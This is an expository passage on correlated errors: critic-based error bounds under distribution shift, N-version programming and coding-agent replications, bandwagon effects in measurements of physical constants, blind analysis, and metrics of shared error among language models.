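One dataset shows why such shifts are hard. In its training photographs, most blond people are women and most dark-haired people are men, while the test photographs mostly show blond men. Networks that have learned to treat a man's face as a sign of dark hair will agree on the wrong answer. Corruptions such as fog probably affect different networks in more varied ways, and so produce more disagreement. *ODP-Bench* leaves out methods that need to train additional models, so its results do not cover the following approach.

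### An error bound from a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on a model's error rather than a best estimate. They train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* between model h and critic g is the difference between their two disagreement rates:

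$$\Delta(h, g) = D_{\text{new}}(h, g) - D_{\text{old}}(h, g).$$

If g gave the correct answer to every input, its disagreements with h would be exactly h's errors. Writing y* for the correct answers, the model's error on the new data is therefore

$$e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{old}} + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

The developer knows the old error but not Δ(h, y*). If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as Δ(h, y*), substituting it into the equation gives an upper bound on the new error. Suppose a model errs on 8% of the old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of them and 30% of the new inputs. The discrepancy is 27 points, so the bound on the new error is 35%.

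The developer must also allow for having only a sample of each kind of data. With $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ inputs and an acceptable failure probability of δ, the allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}.$$

With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, this adds 4.8 points, so the error is at most about 40%. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of the experiments, it adds 19 points.

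The critic is trained to disagree with the model on the new data while fitting the old data about as well as the model does. If the critic were right, the model would be wrong wherever the two disagree. If the critic can't disagree much, the model's error can be high only if the correct labelling is more complicated than anything the critic can learn.

The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the correct answers do not have a larger discrepancy than the trained critic. No one can verify this without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from the allowance for sampling, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Support for the method therefore comes from experiments and from earlier evidence that simple functions of a network's internal features can often classify shifted data well.

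A critic can also expose some errors that agreement between networks would hide. When every network misclassifies the same new kind of image, the critic can disagree with the model on those images without losing agreement on the old data, which contain none of them. But the critic takes only the model's internal features or output scores as input, so it can't treat new images differently from familiar ones if those inputs look the same for both.

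Some methods train a network to represent old and new data similarly, and Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to be less reliable for these networks. They tested them and ordinary networks on 11 collections of images with δ = 1%. The table covers the ordinary networks. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Coverage |
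|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using output scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% |

The confidence threshold was closer to the true accuracy on average, but it overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts. For networks trained to hide the difference between old and new data, coverage fell to 75% for the critic using output scores and 18% for the confidence threshold.

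### Training the critic properly

A computer can't easily maximise the number of disagreements directly, because the count changes in jumps. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore used a smooth *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce. On the old data it is the ordinary loss for matching the model's answers. On the new data it is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s_y - \bar{s}}\big),$$

where $s_y$ is the critic's score for the model's answer and $\bar{s}$ is its average score for all the other answers.

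In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this loss is inconsistent when there are more than two possible answers, meaning that minimising it may not maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can learn any function. The critic then disagrees too little, and the bound on the error is too low.

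The problem arises with inputs that are somewhat more common in the new data than in the old. Suppose a question has three possible answers and one kind of input makes up 8% of the old data and 10% of the new. Disagreeing on it raises the discrepancy by 2 points, so the best critic disagrees. A critic that minimises the loss agrees, because the loss compares the score of the model's answer with the average score of the other two, although disagreement requires only one of them to score higher. With three answers, the two critics differ whenever the input is between 75% and 100% as common in the old data as in the new. With ten answers, the range starts at 56%.

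Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on the new data with $-\log(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the critic gives the model's answer. They present a proof that the new loss is consistent, but the same example suggests consistency needs a further condition. The combined loss is lowest when the critic gives the model's answer a probability of 8/18, or 44%, however it divides the other 56%. If another answer gets more than 44%, the critic disagrees with the model. If the two other answers get 28% each, the model's answer is still the most probable, so the critic agrees and misses the best discrepancy.

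The new loss nevertheless did better in experiments, finding the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Marchant and colleagues also chose some of the new data to make the bound fail. When half of the data was chosen this way, their loss found the largest discrepancy of three losses in every case. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small. Some of the models tested had learned to obscure the difference between old and new data, which makes the bound's assumption doubtful even if the critic is trained perfectly.

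## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before anyone compared language models. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. All N versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

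Some systems use two versions of a program without a vote. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. Other engineers proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that matching outputs were correct, which avoids working out the right answers by hand.

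### The Knight-Leveson experiment

All these uses assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could have missed shared errors.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not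 remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of these inputs, whereas independence predicts fewer than one such input in the million.

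Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the California programs failed on all 71. One of those two failed on only 427 inputs in total, so if their failures were independent, it would have had about a 3% probability of sharing even one failure with the Virginia program.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always with limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first failed every time the second did.

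About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that this happened because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, testing makes each program more reliable but leaves the remaining failures more correlated. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

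The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Inexperience can't fully explain the shared faults, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of them.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write from one specification. The *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on it. Two separately written programs are two random draws from this collection, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

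$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, 30% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.03² = 0.09% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.9%, ten times as many. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the probability that the other also fails rises from 3% to 30%. If the two always give the same wrong output when both fail, an alarm based on their disagreement misses 30% of the first program's failures instead of 3%.

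As programs improve, their failures can become less independent. If only 1% of inputs were hard, each program would fail on 0.3% of inputs and both would fail on 0.09%. Joint failures would be a tenth as common as before, but 100 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

The earlier formulas for recovering accuracy from agreement rates require models to be independent given the true answer. Developing programs separately can at best make them independent given the exact input. This is a weaker condition because inputs with the same true answer can differ in difficulty. The mean squared difficulty is also the part of the error that disagreement does not measure in Madani and colleagues' formula.

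### Methods that find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail is

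$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose each method finds 10% of inputs hard, and 30% of its programs fail on those inputs. The covariance then depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap.

| Inputs hard for both methods | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
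|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs) | 0.9% | ten times as often |
| 5% | 0.45% | five times as often |
| 1% | 0.09% | equally often |
| None | 0% | never |

If the two sets are unrelated, they overlap on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of inputs, and the failures are independent. If they overlap less than that, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. It is hard to know in advance which methods will produce such programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many separately written programs.

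### How much a vote can still gain

Voting can reduce failures even when they are correlated. In the example with 10% hard inputs, at least two of three programs fail on 21.6% of the hard inputs, so a majority vote fails on 2.2% of all inputs, compared with 3% for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on 0.26% of inputs, so the actual improvement is about 31% of what independence would give.

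Adding more versions to a majority vote helps as long as fewer than half of all programs fail on each input. This is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to one input at a time. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, 60% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 6% of all inputs on average, a vote of three on 6.5%, and a vote of very many on nearly 10%. A low average failure rate does not rule this out, because the failures may be concentrated on a few inputs.

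Even when voting helps, it may take many more versions than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on one input in 5,000 on average, with at most 10% of programs failing on the hardest inputs. A system would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Voting can therefore be worthwhile even though writing programs separately does not make their failures independent.

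### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

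More than half of the admitted programs, 27, never failed. Failures among the rest were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

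Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may also contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

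Two other conditions involve comparing angles. The specification doesn't say whether to compare the angle inside the corner or the one outside it, and with limited precision the two can give different results in borderline cases. A program can therefore fail by choosing a reasonable reading that differs from the reference program's. Such failures are arguably the specification's fault, unlike failures on the circle condition, which is clear but easy to get wrong.

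Ron and colleagues also tested majority votes for all 17,296 possible groups of three. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Programs failed together on only 429 inputs, so on at least 10,040 inputs this program alone failed and any two others would outvote it. Without those failures, the single-program average would be 209 lower.

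The shared mistake was much harder to outvote. No group of three failed more than 419 times, and the counts closely fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three contains at least two of these 18 programs 31% of the time, so voting would reduce average failures on those inputs only from 157 for a single program to 131. If more than half of the programs had made the mistake, voting would have increased the average.

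### Which kinds of diversity helped

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a wider test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition-style problems in five languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and the share rose to 72% on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Language models share errors on question-answering tests in much the same way.

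Voting raised average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or group passed every test, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The table gives the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. "Same" means all programs in a group came from the same model, language or type of prompt, and "mixed" means at least two differed in that respect.

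| What varied | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair of models, and groups of five drawn from these two achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

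The comparison with independence treats all tests within each category as equally hard. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from differences in difficulty between tests, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than from a misconception the models share. A vote suffers the same way in either case, but anyone trying to make models fail differently needs to know the cause. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged.

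No mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. The study left out the largest frontier models, so it does not show whether they would benefit more from voting. An operator needs tests with known answers to find out which model is best. Without them, voting gives some protection against choosing a bad program, and most of the gain in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from that protection.

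## Bandwagon effects in measurements of physical constants

Separate physics laboratories have repeatedly measured the same quantity and agreed on a wrong value. Historians call the tendency of measurements from the same period to agree the *bandwagon effect*. The old cases are useful because more precise measurements later established the right value. Each published value comes with a stated error, such as ±6, which is normally one standard deviation. If the error is right and follows a normal curve, the true value lies within that distance of the published value about 68% of the time.

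### The speed of light

In 1935, Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published a measurement of the speed of light that Albert Michelson had begun before his death. They timed light with a rotating mirror and collected almost 3,000 readings over two years. Anderson and Hüttel used a different method, comparing flickering light that had travelled along two paths of different lengths. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists these results and those that overturned them. The last column compares each with today's value, fixed by convention at 299,792.458 km/s.

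| Year | Experimenters | Speed (km/s) | Stated error | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
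| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, combined the early results with others in 1942 and arrived at 299,776 ± 4 km/s. Today's value is about four of those standard deviations higher. The consensus had also moved away from the true value. Time magazine reported that the Pease and Pearson value was almost 14 miles (22 km) per second slower than results from ten years before, so the older figure was within about 4 km/s of today's.

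Radar measurements showed that the official value for the speed of light was wrong. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radio signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. They needed the speed of light to convert those times to distances, and the official value produced systematic discrepancies that largely disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy between American radar distances and ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations, he calculated the speed from the surveyed distances and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had separately analysed the same kind of discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

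In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He did not think that unrelated faults in four methods would all push the result the same way by similar amounts. He attributed the agreement to investigators who, when a result was far from the accepted value, looked for errors until it came close and then stopped looking.

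*The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) also attributes the history mainly to peer pressure, but the 1935 result may not have been as badly wrong as it looks. Birge himself assigned its error of ±6 after separating the readings into a sharply peaked "good" group and a scattered "bad" one. The spread of all the readings is ±13.3, which puts today's value less than 1.5 standard deviations from the 1935 result. This makes the 1935 discrepancy look like ordinary bad luck, but it does not explain why the later results were also low.

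### The electron charge after Millikan

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. In 1913 he published a value of 1.5920 ± 0.0030, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Today's value is 1.6022, about 0.6%, or three standard deviations, higher. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, trace the difference to a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, which Millikan needed to calculate the charge from a drop's motion.

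In a 1974 graduation speech, the physicist Richard Feynman made famous the story that later experimenters kept confirming Millikan's value with only small upward shifts, because nobody wanted to be far from a Nobel laureate's number. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* checked this story against the published values and found a much weaker pattern. Apart from a review article by Birge, only two experiments that did not use oil drops seem tied to Millikan's low value, and today's value is within the stated error of one of them.

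One X-ray measurement does fit Feynman's story. In 1928, Wadlund reported 1.5924 ± 0.0023, almost exactly Millikan's figure and more than four standard deviations below today's. But by the 1930s, physicists widely accepted that X-ray experiments gave a more accurate charge than oil drops. Jesse DuMond, who worked on the constants for three decades, recalled in *Pilgrims' progress in search of the fundamental constants* (Physics Today, 1965) that the conflict between the two methods was what first interested him. The record therefore shows physicists resolving an open disagreement, rather than timidly raising the value little by little. Isaac still counts the episode as a bandwagon effect, which a more precise method ended.

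Later experimenters could also have repeated Millikan's error without deferring to him. If two laboratories use the same wrong value for the viscosity of air in an oil-drop experiment, both will calculate a wrong charge. An X-ray measurement of the charge doesn't depend on the viscosity of air, so it could reveal the error.

### A jump that nobody explained

Physicists once expected the laws of nature to stay the same if every particle were swapped with its antiparticle and left were swapped with right. Particles called neutral kaons violate this rule, known as CP symmetry, and the number |η₊₋| measures by how much. According to Henrion and Fischhoff, six measurements of |η₊₋| before 1973 agreed reasonably well with one another, but later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations.

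The historian Allan Franklin presented this in 1984 as a dramatic bandwagon effect. That reading fits the dates, since the values cluster in one place before 1973 and in another afterwards. But Henrion and Fischhoff say the discrepancy has not been explained in terms of experimental procedure, so it could equally come from an unidentified fault that the early experiments shared. The case is good evidence that six agreeing measurements can all be wrong, but it doesn't establish why.

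### How separate laboratories come to agree

Birge's explanation shows how honest experimenters can reproduce a wrong accepted value. Suppose the true speed of light is 299,792 km/s, the accepted value is 299,776, and an apparatus has three faults that shift its result by −30, +10 and −16. The experimenters first get 299,756. They correct the −30 fault and get 299,786, then correct the +10 fault and get 299,776. Because this matches the accepted value, they publish without finding the last fault. They would have kept looking if the accepted value had been 299,792.

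In the speed-of-light case, the only support for this explanation is Birge's judgement, but two other cases provide more direct evidence. Nichols and Hull measured the pressure of light, and their result agreed with theory to within 1%. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports that a later check of their work found wrong units, logarithms to the wrong base and an incorrect constant. Correcting these errors put the result 10% away from theory. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if their mistakes had worsened the agreement instead of improving it.

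The other case concerns a magnetic property of the electron called the g-factor, which is about 2. Einstein and de Haas expected 1 from their models, and in 1915 they measured 1.02 ± 0.10. The American physicist Barnett, working independently, found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments, reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, and noted that 1.0 was within his error. Barnett's measurements moved away from the correct value after he learned the accepted one, though nobody has identified exactly what changed.

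Experimenters can also reach an expected value by choosing which data or corrections to keep. Millikan wrote that his paper covered every drop from 60 consecutive days. His notebooks show that he left out many, sometimes because the equipment had failed but in a few cases because the calculated charge was too far from what he expected. These omissions are an example of selection, but the faulty viscosity accounts for his low value. The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may have corrected the faults that raised their g-factor but not those that lowered it.

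Withholding odd results is harder to document, because an unpublished result usually leaves no trace. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018) mentions a comparison of national measurement laboratories in which the organisers did not publish the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". Extra scrutiny of surprising results is often justified, though, as it was for early claims of faster-than-light neutrinos, which did not survive to publication.

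Laboratories that rely on the same input can share an error without any of these habits. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changed by 6.5 standard deviations between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in one theoretical calculation. Every experiment that used this calculation, however careful, would have inherited the mistake.

### How often later values fall outside the stated error

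Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the stated errors were consistently too small. They counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 of the old result's standard deviations. This should happen about 2% of the time if new results follow the normal distribution implied by the old value and its error. It happened between about 10% and 40% of the time, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999).

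The recommended values of Planck's constant, which experts combined from the best measurements available, show the same problem. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots these values from 1941 onwards and finds several jumps where successive error ranges do not overlap, including one between 1950 and 1952.

Such surprises show overconfidence, but not necessarily a bandwagon. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, pointed out that laboratories often calculated their stated error from their own observations, made under carefully controlled conditions. A fault that affects every observation equally doesn't increase their spread, so the stated error leaves it out. Two laboratories with unrelated faults of this kind would disagree by more than expected, whereas a bandwagon makes them disagree by less.

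Bailey's study is much larger. It covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five measurements with a stated error, and Bailey excluded those that were obviously not independent. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, with values $x_i$ and $x_j$ and stated errors $u_i$ and $u_j$, Bailey calculated

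$$z_{ij} = \frac{|x_i - x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_j^2}}.$$

A z of 1 means that two results differ by their combined error. In physics, z tended to be smaller for results published close together in time than for results published many years apart. Bailey found no such pattern in medicine.

This supports the bandwagon effect across many quantities, not only the famous ones. As Bailey acknowledges, it doesn't show whether results agree because researchers deferred to earlier values or because they shared methods, since experiments from the same decade also tend to use similar equipment and theory. Closer agreement among results from the same period also doesn't mean that results agree well overall. In particle physics, 2.4% of pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, whereas a normal distribution would predict fewer than one pair in a million.

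### Agreement that is too close

A supervisor who cannot wait for better measurements can still check whether results agree more closely than they should. The *chi-square* statistic compares the spread of n results with their stated errors $\sigma_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average, with more weight on results that have smaller errors. If the errors are independent, normal and correctly stated, χ² averages n − 1. A much larger value means that the stated errors are too small. A much smaller one means that the results are suspiciously close together.

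The four speed-of-light results from 1935 to 1941 have a weighted average of 299,773.3.

| Result | Stated error | Distance from average | Distance divided by error, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299,774 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.014 |
| 299,771 | 15 | −2.3 | 0.024 |
| 299,771 | 10 | −2.3 | 0.053 |
| 299,776 | 14 | 2.7 | 0.037 |

The last column adds up to about 0.13, while the expected total is 3. Four independent results would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Two of the four are Anderson's. Without his earlier one, the probability rises to 5%, so the evidence is only suggestive.

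Measuring the distances from today's value instead gives a χ² of 17.5, where 4 is expected, so the stated errors were not simply too cautious. They were too small to account for the results' distance from the true value, even though they were too large for the scatter among the results. Replacing the ±6 with ±13.3 makes the 1935 result's discrepancy less serious, but it also slightly lowers the probability of such close agreement among the four, to 0.9%.

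If all stated errors are equal and correct and every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, the expected value of χ²/(n − 1) is 1 − ρ. Suppose each laboratory states an error of ±10, made up of ±8 from a constant that all of them use and ±6 from its own apparatus (8² + 6² = 10²). The correlation is then 0.64, and χ²/(n − 1) averages 0.36. But if the laboratories trust the shared constant and state only ±6, the ratio averages 1 and the test shows no sign of the correlation, although the error in the constant shifts every result by the same amount. The test can detect a shared error only if the stated errors include some allowance for it.

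The equivalent for language models is to compare their agreement rate with the rate that independent errors would produce, but calculating that rate requires knowing how accurate the models are.

### Distances to a neighbouring galaxy

Bradley Schaefer applied the same reasoning to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small nearby galaxy that astronomers use to calibrate distances to other galaxies. They express its distance as a *distance modulus*, a logarithmic measure in which a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 5% in distance. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8, a much wider spread than expected from their stated errors. That year, a prominent Hubble Space Telescope project adopted 18.50 ± 0.10.

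The scatter then fell well below what the stated errors implied. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (Schaefer, 2007) gives a χ² of 0.23 per degree of freedom for a published list of 14 later measurements, and agreement that close would occur by chance about once in 450 times. In a fuller list of 31 papers from after 2002, 68% of the values differed from 18.50 by less than half their stated error, compared with an expected 38%.

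The fuller list also shows that a few outliers can dominate chi-square. Three outlying results contributed most of the total and hid the clustering of the rest, so the ratio was 0.65, which is only mildly surprising. Schaefer therefore used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of distances with the expected one and is little affected by outliers. This test gave a probability of 0.0023.

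Close agreement can also come from shared data or from stated errors that are too large. Schaefer found that only two of the 31 papers overlapped substantially with others, and that similar overlaps had existed before 2001, when the values were widely scattered. Overstated errors would explain the clustering only if astronomers, after years of understating their errors, had suddenly begun to state errors about twice as large as they should have been.

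The Small Magellanic Cloud, a companion galaxy, is a useful comparison because astronomers measure its distance in much the same ways, but the Hubble project had not set a value for it. The table gives the median difference between the measured distances and the reference value, in units of the stated error. The expected median is 0.68.

| Period | Large Magellanic Cloud | Small Magellanic Cloud |
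|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 1.24 | 1.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| From 2003 | 0.43 | 1.2 |

If better methods had caused the clustering, both galaxies should show it. Only five measurements of the smaller galaxy date from 2003 or later, which weakens this comparison, but together with the timing it makes a bandwagon effect the most plausible explanation. The value of 18.50 could still be right, but the 31 agreeing papers provide less evidence for it than 31 independent ones would, so Schaefer recommends an uncertainty of 0.10 instead of the 0.02 that their average seemed to justify.

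### Blind analysis

Experimenters can't stop at the accepted value if they don't know when they have reached it. In a *blind analysis*, someone adds a secret number to the data before the researchers analyse it:

1. The researchers look for faults, choose corrections and decide which data to keep, seeing only the shifted result.
2. They declare the analysis finished and commit to publishing.
3. The secret number comes out, and they subtract it.

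If the secret shift were 37 km/s, an experimenter with a result of 299,776 would see 299,813 and have no idea whether it matched.

A search for free quarks shows how much this can change a result. Quarks should carry charges of one third or two thirds of the electron's. William Fairbank's group measured small niobium spheres and found charges of −0.343 ± 0.011, 0.001 ± 0.033 and 0.328 ± 0.007, which appeared to be a striking success. Other groups found no free quarks, so Fairbank's group repeated the complicated calculations with a random offset added to the data. According to Jeng, the charges then came out as 0.189 ± 0.02 and 0.253 ± 0.02, which matched no major theory.

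The Fermilab experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, went further in 2021. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups analysed different parts of the data with different statistical techniques, and each added a secret shift of its own. They removed these shifts only after every group had finished, and learned the clock's true rate only after comparing results and deciding to publish. This procedure left no opportunity to withhold an unwelcome answer. It also prevented the groups from being influenced by one another's results or by earlier experiments. Keeping language models from seeing each other's answers serves a similar purpose.

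Blinding does not correct a mistake that the experimenters share before they start. If Millikan and his successors had all analysed their oil drops blind, they would still have used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air and obtained the same low value for the electron's charge.

The comparisons between laboratories in Bailey's study come close to testing whether knowledge of earlier results suppresses disagreement. Several laboratories receive the same sample, such as a piece of archaeological material to date, and none knows the expected value or the others' results. These laboratories disagreed more often than researchers in the other fields, with 12% of pairs more than five combined errors apart. This is what one would expect if knowing earlier results does suppress disagreement, although the measurements also differ in kind from those in the other fields. Bailey warns that even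 these laboratories share procedures and types of instrument, so fully independent ones would probably disagree even more.

The best agreement in the study came from six national laboratories that share methods and regularly compare their measurements of physical standards such as length and mass. Bailey cautions that such consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. When researchers developed a new way to define the kilogram by counting silicon atoms, they found inconsistencies with earlier measurements from watt balances, which compare a weight with an electromagnetic force.

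## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure how often language models share errors by using questions with known answers. The overall agreement rate is a poor measure because accurate models agree mostly by being right. A high disagreement rate is also hard to interpret, because it may only show that the models are often wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models disagreed on 16% to 76% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and concludes that language models make different mistakes. But two independent models that are each right half the time would disagree on 72% of ten-option questions.

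### Three measures of shared error

The simplest correction is to look only at questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. Another is to write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and calculate the correlation between the two models' lists. If the models' error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, and both are wrong on a share w of questions, this correlation is

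$$\phi = \frac{w - e_Ae_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}}.$$

Goel and colleagues propose a third measure, *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). It compares the observed agreement rate with the rate for two independent models of the same accuracy. For models with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ on questions with m options,

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - a_{\text{exp}}}{1 - a_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad a_{\text{exp}} = p_Ap_B + \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{m-1}.$$

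The second term of $a_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 if they always agree.

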